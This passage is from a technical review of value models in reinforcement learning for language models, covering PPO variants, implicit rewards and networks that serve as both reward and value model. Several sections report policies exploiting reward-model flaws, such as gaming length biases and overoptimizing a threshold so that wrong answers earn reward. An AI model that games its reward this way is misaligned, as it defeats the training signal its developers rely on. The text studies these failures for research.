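A stronger test, which Kazemnejad and colleagues used in the VinePPO experiments, compares the value model's prediction at one point of an answer with the average reward of many continuations from there. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested 64 answers at 19 points each. They sampled 128 continuations per point and added more, up to 256, until the 95% confidence interval was within 0.04 on either side. Where the true success rate is near 50%, even 256 continuations leave a margin of about 0.06. The whole test takes between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations, so it suits occasional studies rather than every training step. Its results apply only to the policy that wrote the continuations.

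The same samples can show whether the value model ranks alternatives correctly, which matters more for the policy than the exact numbers. The result depends on the test. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary PPO value model ordered about 78% of pairs correctly at the last point tested, but at picking the best of several unfinished answers to one prompt, it scored about 15% on a scale where chance is zero. A value model with access to information hidden from the policy reached about 94% and 50% respectively on the same two tests.

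*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports that the size of the predicted gap also matters. The policy proposed four actions at each step, a copy of the environment carried out each one, and the value model rated the resulting states. The value model ranked the actions correctly 53% of the time in the half of comparisons with the smallest predicted gaps, and 71% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Each true value came from only three continuations, so some apparent mistakes were probably noise in the test. Although the value model was close to guessing on half of the comparisons, choosing the action it rated highest raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals.

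### What both tests leave out

Both tests compare predictions with rewards, which in RLHF come from the reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model is a fixed stand-in for quality and that the value model's targets come from the reward model's scores.

A value model can therefore pass both tests while the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Having people judge some of the continuations could reveal those mistakes, but it isn't feasible to have them judge all 156,000.

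### Predictions that stay flat within an answer

Li and colleagues used their test on a 4-billion-parameter model during PPO training on mathematics problems. The sampled values often changed sharply from one point in an answer to the next, as the policy found the key step or made a mistake. The value model's predictions barely changed, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening and found it in both correct and incorrect answers, throughout training.

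As training went on, the value model's average prediction for an answer became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from differences within answers.

The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a small game in which a player tries to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The researchers could compare the predictions with the true values in this game. The predictions became smoother and less accurate as they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed.

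### How the squared loss penalizes movement

Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the loss. With one reward R at the end and λ = 1, the target at every token is R. Write vₜ for the prediction at token t and v̄ for the average of all T predictions in the answer. Each error can be divided in two:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(vₜ − v̄)(v̄ − R). Over the whole answer the differences vₜ − v̄ add up to zero, so the cross term disappears and leaves

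(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The first part of the loss is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss directly penalizes any change in the prediction over the course of the answer.

Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem until a good step halfway through raises it to 90%, and the final answer is correct. Accurate predictions average 0.7 and have a loss of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Predicting 0.7 throughout would have given a loss of only 0.09.

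Accurate predictions still have a lower loss than flat ones over many answers. If the halfway step is just as often a bad one that lowers the chance to 10%, accurate predictions have an average loss of 0.17, against 0.25 for predicting 0.5 everywhere. A network that saw enough answers from similar points would therefore learn the correct values. But a single answer contains no information about where its value changed, and the policy keeps changing before the evidence builds up.

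The other proposed cause is repetition. Two neighbouring points in an answer differ by one token, so the network represents them almost identically and the loss pushes both predictions in nearly the same direction. An 8,000-token answer contains thousands of these nearly identical points, which tend to make the predictions more alike.

### Training the value model on a few separated tokens

One remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth point at 95%. The value model still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy learns from those predictions as before.

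To measure the effect on flattening, Li and colleagues subtracted each answer's average from both the predictions and the sampled values, leaving only the variation within each answer. The squared error fell by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. SP³O trains the value model at these points, so the figures are weaker evidence about the text in between.

The policies improved as well. The scores are average accuracies in percent on seven mathematics tests and on six tests of other kinds of reasoning:

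| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over ordinary PPO is seven to eight points for the smaller model but only two for the larger one. PPO did unusually badly on the smaller model, where it also scored below GRPO, so the two-point gain may be more representative.

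The ablations make the explanation less certain. Training on three, four or eight points worked well, while 16 or 64 points did little better than ordinary PPO. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6% on the mathematics tests, slightly worse than PPO. Random points restrict the variance penalty to three predictions just as fixed ones do, so a smaller penalty alone can't explain the gain. Coverage of the end of the answer also matters. Without the extra point in long answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

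It is also unclear why the policy improved so much. With λ = 1, a better value model can help only by making the updates less noisy. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO, a far more accurate value model changed the policy's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

### Value models that reason before they predict

Shan and colleagues blame the value model's design rather than its loss. An ordinary value model scores an unfinished answer in a single pass, which limits it to a fixed number of sequential computing steps. They cite proofs that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, some value functions need more steps than that. The proofs concern specially constructed tasks, so they don't establish that the same is true for mathematics problems.

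In more direct experiments, they froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs at each size. Larger value models were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. It does this after every segment of roughly 120 tokens. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a value depends on who will finish the answer. Without training for the task, even GPT-5 was a poor judge of this. GenAC first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

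1 − (r − v)²

where r is the actual result and v its prediction. This reward is highest on average when v equals the true chance of success.

With this design, larger models did make smaller errors. On new problems from the training source, the squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary value model. The test used 16 continuations per point, and sampling noise alone can add up to 0.016 to both figures, so the real improvement is probably larger than it looks. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the error fell by half. GenAC was also better at picking the best of several next segments:

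| Segments to choose from | Chance | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The effect on the policy was modest. Over six mathematics tests, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% in the only run reported. PPO with a pretrained ordinary value model averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Including pretraining, GenAC took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO with the pretrained value model and 4.5 times as much as GRPO. Shan and colleagues didn't try to minimize the computation, and estimate that scoring fewer segments would reduce it considerably.

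### Switching the value model off when it adds noise

EVPO leaves the value model as it is and decides at each training step whether to use it:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt and compute the explained variance within that group.
2. If it is above zero, subtract the value model's predictions from the rewards, as in PPO.
3. If it is zero or below, subtract the group's average reward, as in GRPO.

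The value model keeps training either way. Explained variance can be high just because the value model predicts which problems are harder. Computing the figure within a group of responses to the same problem removes this weakness.

By the formula above, the advantages have variance N + E with the value model and N + S with the group average, so choosing by the sign of S − E always gives the smaller variance. This guarantee assumes that the true explained variance is known, but the algorithm estimates it from a handful of answers.

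Pan and colleagues first tested whether a noisy value model harms performance. In FrozenLake, they added random noise to a trained value model's predictions, and performance fell steadily as the noise increased. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the value model's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of PPO. Replacing its predictions with the average reward during the first 50 steps sped up learning, and so did training the value model alone for 200 steps beforehand.

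The main results are the best success rates, in percent, that each method reached during training:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each figure comes from 16 attempts at each of only 32 problems, so the lead of about four points in mathematics could be partly luck. The lead in Sokoban is much too large for luck to explain. Thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 all did worse than a threshold of zero. Pan and colleagues didn't test learned reward models, and they note that explained variance may behave differently with them.

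*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) blends the two baselines instead of switching between them, using the proportions that best predict the returns. It also gives the value model information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer, or the other answers in the group and their rewards. In four experiments, this value model led to higher rewards than an ordinary one. It also beat the group average in all three experiments that compared them.

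### Warming up the value model of a terminal agent

Developers can also avoid the early period of bad predictions by starting from a value model already trained on similar tasks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *T1* for a 122-billion-parameter model that works in a computer's command line for up to 300 turns. The reward was the number of automatic checks the finished work passed, divided by 20. The system made only one attempt at each task per step, so it could not use a group average instead.

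For the warm-up, they trained a policy and a value model together in one pass through about 14,600 other terminal tasks, then kept only the value model. ByteDance's value pretraining instead keeps the policy frozen. At the start of the main run, two batches were enough to recalibrate the warmed-up value model.

Explained variance was never negative in that run and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without the warm-up, it started at −33.6, meaning the errors varied almost 35 times as much as the returns, and it was below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The two runs also differed in their rewards, tasks and starting policies, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference, and it is unclear how much the warm-up contributed to the agent's final result, a rise from 49.4% to 64.0% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test.

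Experiments with a smaller model show why explained variance can mislead. Doubling the value model's learning rate, from 10 to 20 times the policy's, raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the rewards were the limiting factor. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero, a value model can predict those zeros accurately without helping the policy improve.

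### Whether value models resist reward hacking

Shan and colleagues argue that value models resist reward hacking because their estimates act only as a baseline. This holds only at λ = 1, where the value model's errors cancel on average. They trained GenAC with λ = 1, so the argument is sound for their own experiments.

Venkatraman and colleagues explain that the errors cancel only if any hidden information the value model uses doesn't depend on the token being judged. The value model can therefore use a reference answer, but not the rest of the policy's own answer or its reward. EVPO departs slightly from this condition because it uses the answers' rewards to help choose which baseline to subtract. Li and colleagues add that the errors don't cancel exactly in any one batch. When PPO reuses a batch for several updates, the errors can also affect which tokens reach its limit on policy changes.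 These effects can make training worse, but they don't consistently reward the policy for fooling the value model.

Bootstrapping does, as in the earlier example with the word "wait". A value model that reasons in words is also vulnerable, because its input includes the policy's text and it could learn to assign higher values to text that sounds confident.

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) lowers λ all the way to 0. Its method, AC2, takes part of an old answer and has the policy write several continuations, stopping each after 10,000 tokens. The value model then in effect serves as a reward model: it scores each unfinished result, and the advantage is that score minus the group's average. A scoring error shared by all the continuations cancels, but if the value model overrates one of them by 0.2, the policy learns from the difference as if it were real.

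Wen and colleagues therefore use these scores only on problems where the policy has succeeded at least once and the value model's recent predictions were close to the actual average reward. On a quarter of those problems, they still let the policy finish its answers to keep checking the predictions. AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% on a test of olympiad proofs with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%. Without the check on each problem, progress stopped early. However, the check covers only the prediction made before the continuations begin. It doesn't test whether the value model ranks their endpoints correctly, and the policy learns from that ranking.

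## One network as both reward model and value model

AC2 rewards the policy with a value model's predictions, but only on selected problems. Other methods use one network to supply both the reward and the value estimate. This saves memory and avoids the fault that arises when a value model starts as a copy of a reward model that never learned to score unfinished text. However, a single error in the shared network can affect both the reward and the value estimate.

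### Q-values learned directly from comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that learning from comparisons can involve four networks (a reward model, two critics and a policy), with errors passing from one to the next. They removed the reward model. Under a fixed policy the rewards determine the Q-values, and the reverse is also true, because the usual recursion can be rearranged:

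r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

If a Q-network values an action at 50 and the next state at 50, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it implies a reward of 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. Inverse preference learning adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the Q-network to predict which clip people chose. Between these adjustments, an ordinary reinforcement learning step moves the values towards those of the best policy.

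Comparisons can then correct Q-values directly. If one Q-value is too high by 10 and the next state's value is right, the implied reward is also too high by 10, and comparisons that include that step tend to contradict it. But if every value is too high by 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, each implied reward is too high by only 0.1, and this error cancels out in comparisons between clips of equal length.

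Because of this blind spot, the implied rewards and the Q-values could rise together without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing the square of each implied reward. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 73.6 to 10.4 on a simulated hopping task and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task where a robot arm moves a can.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on eight tasks with fixed data and human comparisons. By their count, it matched or beat their own version with a reward model on six, but its average score was lower, at 79.2 against 83.7. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2, which they attribute to avoiding the reward model's errors. However, that whole difference comes from one hopping task, and the two methods varied about equally on the other seven.

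They also describe a new source of instability. The implied reward and the policy both change throughout training, so the Q-network has to fit people's choices while tracking a changing policy.

### The reward inside a language model

A similar idea became popular for language models through direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model. It relies on the formula given earlier for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

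r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the log-ratio can serve as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training the reward model then also trains the policy.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the ratio means for a single token. For the best policy,

β log[π(token)/π_ref(token)] = r + V*(text after the token) − V*(text before it)

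where V* is the best achievable future reward after subtracting the drift penalty. This is potential-based shaping again, so a DPO-trained model's token scores act as advantages. The model's raw outputs for the possible next tokens can likewise be read as optimal Q-values for some reward, though nothing guarantees that this reward is the one people had in mind.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that the result does not depend on DPO's particular loss. Any training that writes the reward as this log-ratio also produces scores for unfinished answers. The sum of the token scores so far equals

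β log E[e^(r/β)]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. This quantity lies between the average final reward and the highest possible one. With a large β it approaches the average, and with a small β the maximum.

The difference between the average score and the formula's value can be large. Suppose the reference model's completions of an answer score 1 only 1% of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.01, but at β = 0.05, the setting Yuan and colleagues used, the formula gives 0.77. That value is right only if the policy can move far enough from the reference model to find the rare success, and is far too high until then.

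This approach is attractive in practice because it takes less computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by sampling continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on finished answers. Their implicit scores were also better than Math-Shepherd's at choosing among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem.

### PRIME and its changing reward model

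Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these scores during reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy, the reward model and the reference model as copies of one language model, so the reward model initially gives every token a reward of zero. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The policy writes four answers to each problem, and a verifier checks them.
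2. The reward model trains to predict the verifier's results.
3. Its log-ratios give a reward for every token.
4. The policy learns from those rewards and the verifier's results together.

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for training on the verifier's results alone. Each step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

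Updating the reward model was important. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 additional answers and then froze it. It was initially very accurate at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but became less accurate as the policy changed. The versions that kept learning from the policy's answers became more accurate.

They then asked whether the network works better as a reward model or a value model, and found a clear advantage for the reward model. The two uses are closer than this suggests. Let v be the network's running total of token scores and R the verifier's result. The advantages are:

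As a value model: R − v(text before the token)

As a reward model: R + v(full answer) − v(text before the token)

The second line follows because the token rewards from that point on add up to the change in the total. Both versions subtract the same baseline, but the second also rewards the policy based on the network's score for the finished answer. The comparison tests the effect of that extra reward, so it doesn't show that value estimates are useless.

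The baseline was also on the wrong scale. The reward model's loss uses the function σ to turn v into a probability, so v is about 2.2 for a 90% chance of being correct, while R is at most 1. This mismatch may have made v a poor baseline, although an ordinary value model, which predicts R directly, did no better than having no value model.

### Why implicit rewards misjudge paraphrases

Earlier researchers noticed that implicit reward models often rank new answers less accurately than ordinary reward models do. One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit reward model recognized correct routes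 in 99.3% of new pairs but could not write a single correct route.

Their explanation is that an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, so raising one answer's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. An ordinary reward model scores an internal summary of the whole text, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning. In tests with six language models, ordinary reward models were more reliable on paraphrased and translated answers. Implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming, so their weakness is mainly with changes in wording.

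The policy controls the wording that a merged network scores, so if two phrasings of the same reasoning earn different scores, the policy can raise its reward without reasoning any better.

### Two added losses for unfinished answers

A merged network doesn't have to use log-ratios. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta keeps the ordinary design, with one number as the output, and trains that number to be meaningful at every token. The method is called temporally coherent reward modelling. Let rₖ be the output after k tokens and r_K the output at the end. The method adds two terms to the usual comparison loss:

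Lookahead: the sum of (rₖ − r_K)² over all the earlier tokens

Smoothness: the sum of (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)² over all neighbouring tokens

The lookahead term is the loss for a value model with Monte Carlo targets, and the smoothness term is the loss for a value model with bootstrapped targets. Their weights in the main experiments are 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

Both terms are smallest when rₖ is the expected final score. For any prediction p of an uncertain score Z,

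E[(Z − p)²] = Var(Z) + (E[Z] − p)²

The expected squared error of a prediction p for a final score Z is Var(Z) + (p − E[Z])². The prediction affects only the second term, which is zero when p = E[Z]. If the answers that share a given opening end with scores of 2 and −1 equally often, predicting 0.5 has an average loss of 2.25, while predicting 2 has a loss of 4.5. The smoothness term gives the same result one token at a time. The last prediction before the end becomes the expected final score, the one before it becomes the expected value of that prediction, and so on back to the first token.

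In each term, the training code treats the later output as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through it. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by changing the final score to match the earlier guesses. The smoothness term would also pull each output towards both of its neighbours, so the output would settle halfway between them. If the previous output was 0 and a new token raised the expected final score to 2, the output would be 1 instead of 2.

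The evidence for this choice is inconsistent. The paper reports that final accuracy drops faster when gradients pass through the lookahead target, but its tables show the opposite. With a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 88.3% when the gradient was stopped and 90.8% when it was allowed through. At the weight used in the main experiments, the two accuracies were almost the same.

### Accuracy on half-finished answers

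Nikulkov trained reward models on about 72,000 pairs of answers and tested whether they could pick the better answer in new pairs after seeing only the first half of each. The table also includes an implicit reward model trained on the same data. All figures are percentages:

| Starting model | Ordinary, half | Implicit, half | Coherent, half | Ordinary, full | Coherent, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
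| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 75.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

Most ordinary reward models were close to guessing when they scored half-finished answers, while the new method reached up to 88.9% and kept its accuracy on full answers. The paper describes this as an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the ordinary model of the same size scored 60.1%. The gain was small for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Implicit reward models did better on half-finished answers at the smallest sizes, but scored 6 to 11 points lower than ordinary ones on full answers.

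The outputs still only approximate the expected final score. If they matched it exactly, the remaining error (the final score minus the prediction) would be uncorrelated with the prediction. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so answers with high predictions tended to finish even higher. The network's predictions changed too little in response to the text so far. The score also often jumped at the end token, partly because before then the answer could still have gone on to include a mistake.

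Even an exact expectation would be an average over the continuations in the training data, while PPO needs the average over the current policy's continuations. Because the target is the network's own final score, even a perfectly coherent version would reproduce that score's mistakes.

### One network in PPO

Nikulkov then used the network as both the reward model and the value model in PPO, with an 8-billion-parameter policy. In one version, the whole network stayed frozen. In another, a small set of extra weights learned to adjust the value estimates, while the rewards still came from the frozen network.

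| | Ordinary PPO | Extra weights | Fully frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB | 54.8 GB |
| Time per step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s | 54.1 s |

Both versions used 27% less memory, and the frozen one was also 19% faster. Gemini 3 Pro compared the version with extra weights to ordinary PPO on answers to 1,000 prompts. It rated the version with extra weights better on 33.7% of prompts and ordinary PPO better on 34.3%. The rest were ties or changed with the order of the answers. The fully frozen version was not compared this way, but a separate reward model gave it scores comparable to ordinary PPO's.

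These runs used λ = 1, so they show that the value estimates were good enough as a baseline, but not that policy training could safely bootstrap from them.

### A value model frozen and used as the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Unlocking the Critic*, turning a value model into the reward model. When a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a value model trained on Monte Carlo returns learns the probability that an answer will be correct. Its prediction at the last token therefore estimates the probability that the finished answer is correct.

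Their method is called reward-free policy optimization, but it uses rewards derived from earlier verified answers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and a value model with ordinary PPO for 800 steps, during which a verifier checked about 563,000 answers. They then froze the value model and resumed training the policy from step 700 without a verifier. The frozen network supplied the reward for each answer and the baseline for each token.

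The value model scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time, or 84% when both were answers to the same problem. The first figure is higher because the model can also recognize easy problems, where answers are more often correct.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found that its raw score was unusable as a reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same result, longer answers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Over the run, the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Validation accuracy fell by 17 points after 100 steps and by 32 points after 230. That run used an earlier policy and value model, but when the final pair was run with an uncorrected score, the policy also shortened its answers, by 35% in 87 steps.

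### The length correction and the threshold

Long answers really are wrong more often, so a correction that removed all the effect of length would also remove useful information. Li and colleagues separated the two effects with 512 checked answers:

1. Divide the answers into ten groups by length.
2. In each group, find how far the average score of the correct answers is from the average for all correct answers. Do the same for the wrong answers.
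3. Average the two differences, and subtract the result from the score of every answer in that length group.
4. Choose a threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are actually correct.

Suppose the correct answers in the shortest group score 0.10 above the average for all correct answers, and the wrong ones score 0.14 above the average for all wrong answers. Every answer in that group then loses 0.12, the average of the two differences. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5215, so an answer in that group with a raw score of 0.60 would drop to 0.48 and earn 0 instead of 1. The final rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 answers.

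The threshold limits how much reward the policy can gain from any remaining bias. Once an answer scores above 0.5215, raising its score further adds no reward. The policy can still gain reward by raising a wrong answer's score above the threshold.

### Continuous scores that rose and then collapsed

To test the threshold, Li and colleagues also used the score itself as the reward, with different amounts of length correction. The percentages in the first column compare the size of the correction with the gap between correct and wrong answers. Accuracy is on the 2026 AIME, where the starting policy scored 21.2%:

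| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (ordinary PPO) | 25.0 | 21.7 | about 0% |
| Score, no correction | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Score, 16% correction | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| Score, 34% correction | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| Score, 56% correction | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| Threshold (average of three runs) | 25.7 | 21.2 | −2% to −7% |

Continuous scores produced both the highest result in the table, 29.2, and the lowest final result, 16.2. In the run that ended at 16.2, the correction subtracted 0.11 for the shortest answers and added 0.13 for the longest. This difference of 0.24 was almost as large as the typical gap between a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, so the policy could gain nearly as much from length as from correctness. By the end, 97% of its answers reached the length limit, and a typical answer stated its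 result 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

Li and colleagues take the peak as a sign of how much a value model has learned. The peak comes from a single test of 30 problems in one run, but that run stayed ahead of the others even after they corrected for choosing the best of many tests. To benefit from the peak, a developer would need verified problems to know when to stop the run.

With the threshold, all three runs went more than 300 steps without collapsing. One of them averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO. The starting policy scored 40.0%, so the two policies gained only 1.1 and 1.8 points. The experiment is better evidence that the reward was stable than that it could replace a verifier over a long period of improvement.

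Training also showed early signs of overoptimization. At first, the share of answers that earned a reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. After 300 steps, the gap was about five points, while the true success rate on the training problems had risen by only one or two. Most of the increase in reward therefore came from wrong answers that passed the threshold. The network still ranked answers about as well as before, but the threshold no longer fitted the policy's answers.

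### Rewards for answers that never finish

Unlike a verifier, a value model can score an answer cut off at the length limit. This could save a lot of time, because generating long answers is often the slowest part of training. Li and colleagues tested a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half the answers unfinished. After they refitted the length correction, training with the frozen network still gave slightly better validation results than training with a verifier under the same limit (47.6% against 46.6%), and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. Ordinary PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens reached 48.3%, but used 47% more GPU-hours than the frozen network.

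A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short. Only 0.7% of answers finished, and only 21% of those the network rated above the threshold were correct. During training with this limit, the success rate on training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on validation problems, which allowed full-length answers, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The policy had probably adapted to the short limit and become worse at longer reasoning. This run used the uncorrected score, so it doesn't show whether the correction and threshold would have helped.

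When Li and colleagues cut long answers down to 1,024 tokens instead of generating new ones under that limit, 88% of the highly rated answers were correct. Cutting answers takes less compute, but that test alone would not have revealed the danger. Answers written under a strict limit evidently differ from the openings of long ones.

Freezing the value model shortened each training step by 28%. A run of 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, but training the value model had taken 901. Freezing it would reduce total compute only after more than eight such runs, unless the developer needed the first stage anyway to produce the starting policy.

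### Large updates as a cause of instability

Li and colleagues also argue that the instability that led developers to abandon value models came from how they updated the policy, not from the value model. PPO programs usually make several updates from each batch of answers. Among 74 of the team's runs, training failed in 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch, but in only 8 of the 45 with one. All 25 runs with one update and 1,024 answers per batch remained stable. The team counted a run as a failure if the policy's choices became far less varied or far more random, regardless of its accuracy.

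The evidence supports smaller updates as a practical rule, but the runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits and rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the most stable group was also the one that used their final reward, which makes the causes hard to separate.

The results also don't contradict ByteDance's diagnosis. ByteDance's failing value model was a copy of a reward model and used λ = 0.95. Li and colleagues gave theirs a new output layer, trained it alone for 30 steps before the policy started learning, and set λ to 1. Their main runs therefore didn't have the faults that ByteDance identified, so they can't show whether small updates alone would have prevented that collapse.

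### The loss of a second opinion

Suppose a merged network adds 0.3 to its estimate for any text that contains a certain phrase, and the policy trains on the continuous score with λ = 1. Each token's advantage is the final score minus the estimate before that token. The phrase therefore adds 0.3 to the advantage of every token up to and including its last one. It doesn't change the advantages of later tokens, because it raises both the final score and the estimates before those tokens by 0.3.

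With a separate value model that hasn't yet learned this mistake, every token in the answer would gain 0.3. The average update is the same in both cases because the baseline cancels out, but the merged network assigns the undeserved reward more precisely to the words that produced it. The error therefore doesn't cancel when the reward and the baseline share it, and the policy may learn to exploit it with less noise.

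How much independent checking the merger removes depends on where the rewards came from before. In ordinary RLHF, the value model provided little independent check on the reward model, so merging the two, as Nikulkov did, loses little. Reward-free policy optimization loses more because it replaces a verifier whose results could have differed from the network's. The usual checks on the value model don't make up for this loss, since explained variance would only compare the frozen network with its own rewards.

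The two jobs also conflict, because a reward should keep its meaning as the policy changes, while a value estimate has to change with the policy. A frozen network gives a stable reward but increasingly outdated values, which at λ = 1 only add noise. If the network trained on its own scores, its values could follow the policy, but it would get no new information about which answers are good. PRIME gets that information by training on fresh results from a verifier. Nikulkov's extra weights let the values change while the reward stays fixed, which partly separates the two models again.

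Li and colleagues tested a compromise in which the verifier supplied the reward for a random half of the answers. After 300 steps, the share of answers rewarded was 1.3 percentage points above the share that were correct, compared with about five points without the verifier. Much of that reduction is automatic, because the verified half can't contain wrongly rewarded answers. But the gap was only 2.6 points among the answers that the frozen network scored, so the verified answers seem to have reduced how much the policy exploited the network's mistakes.
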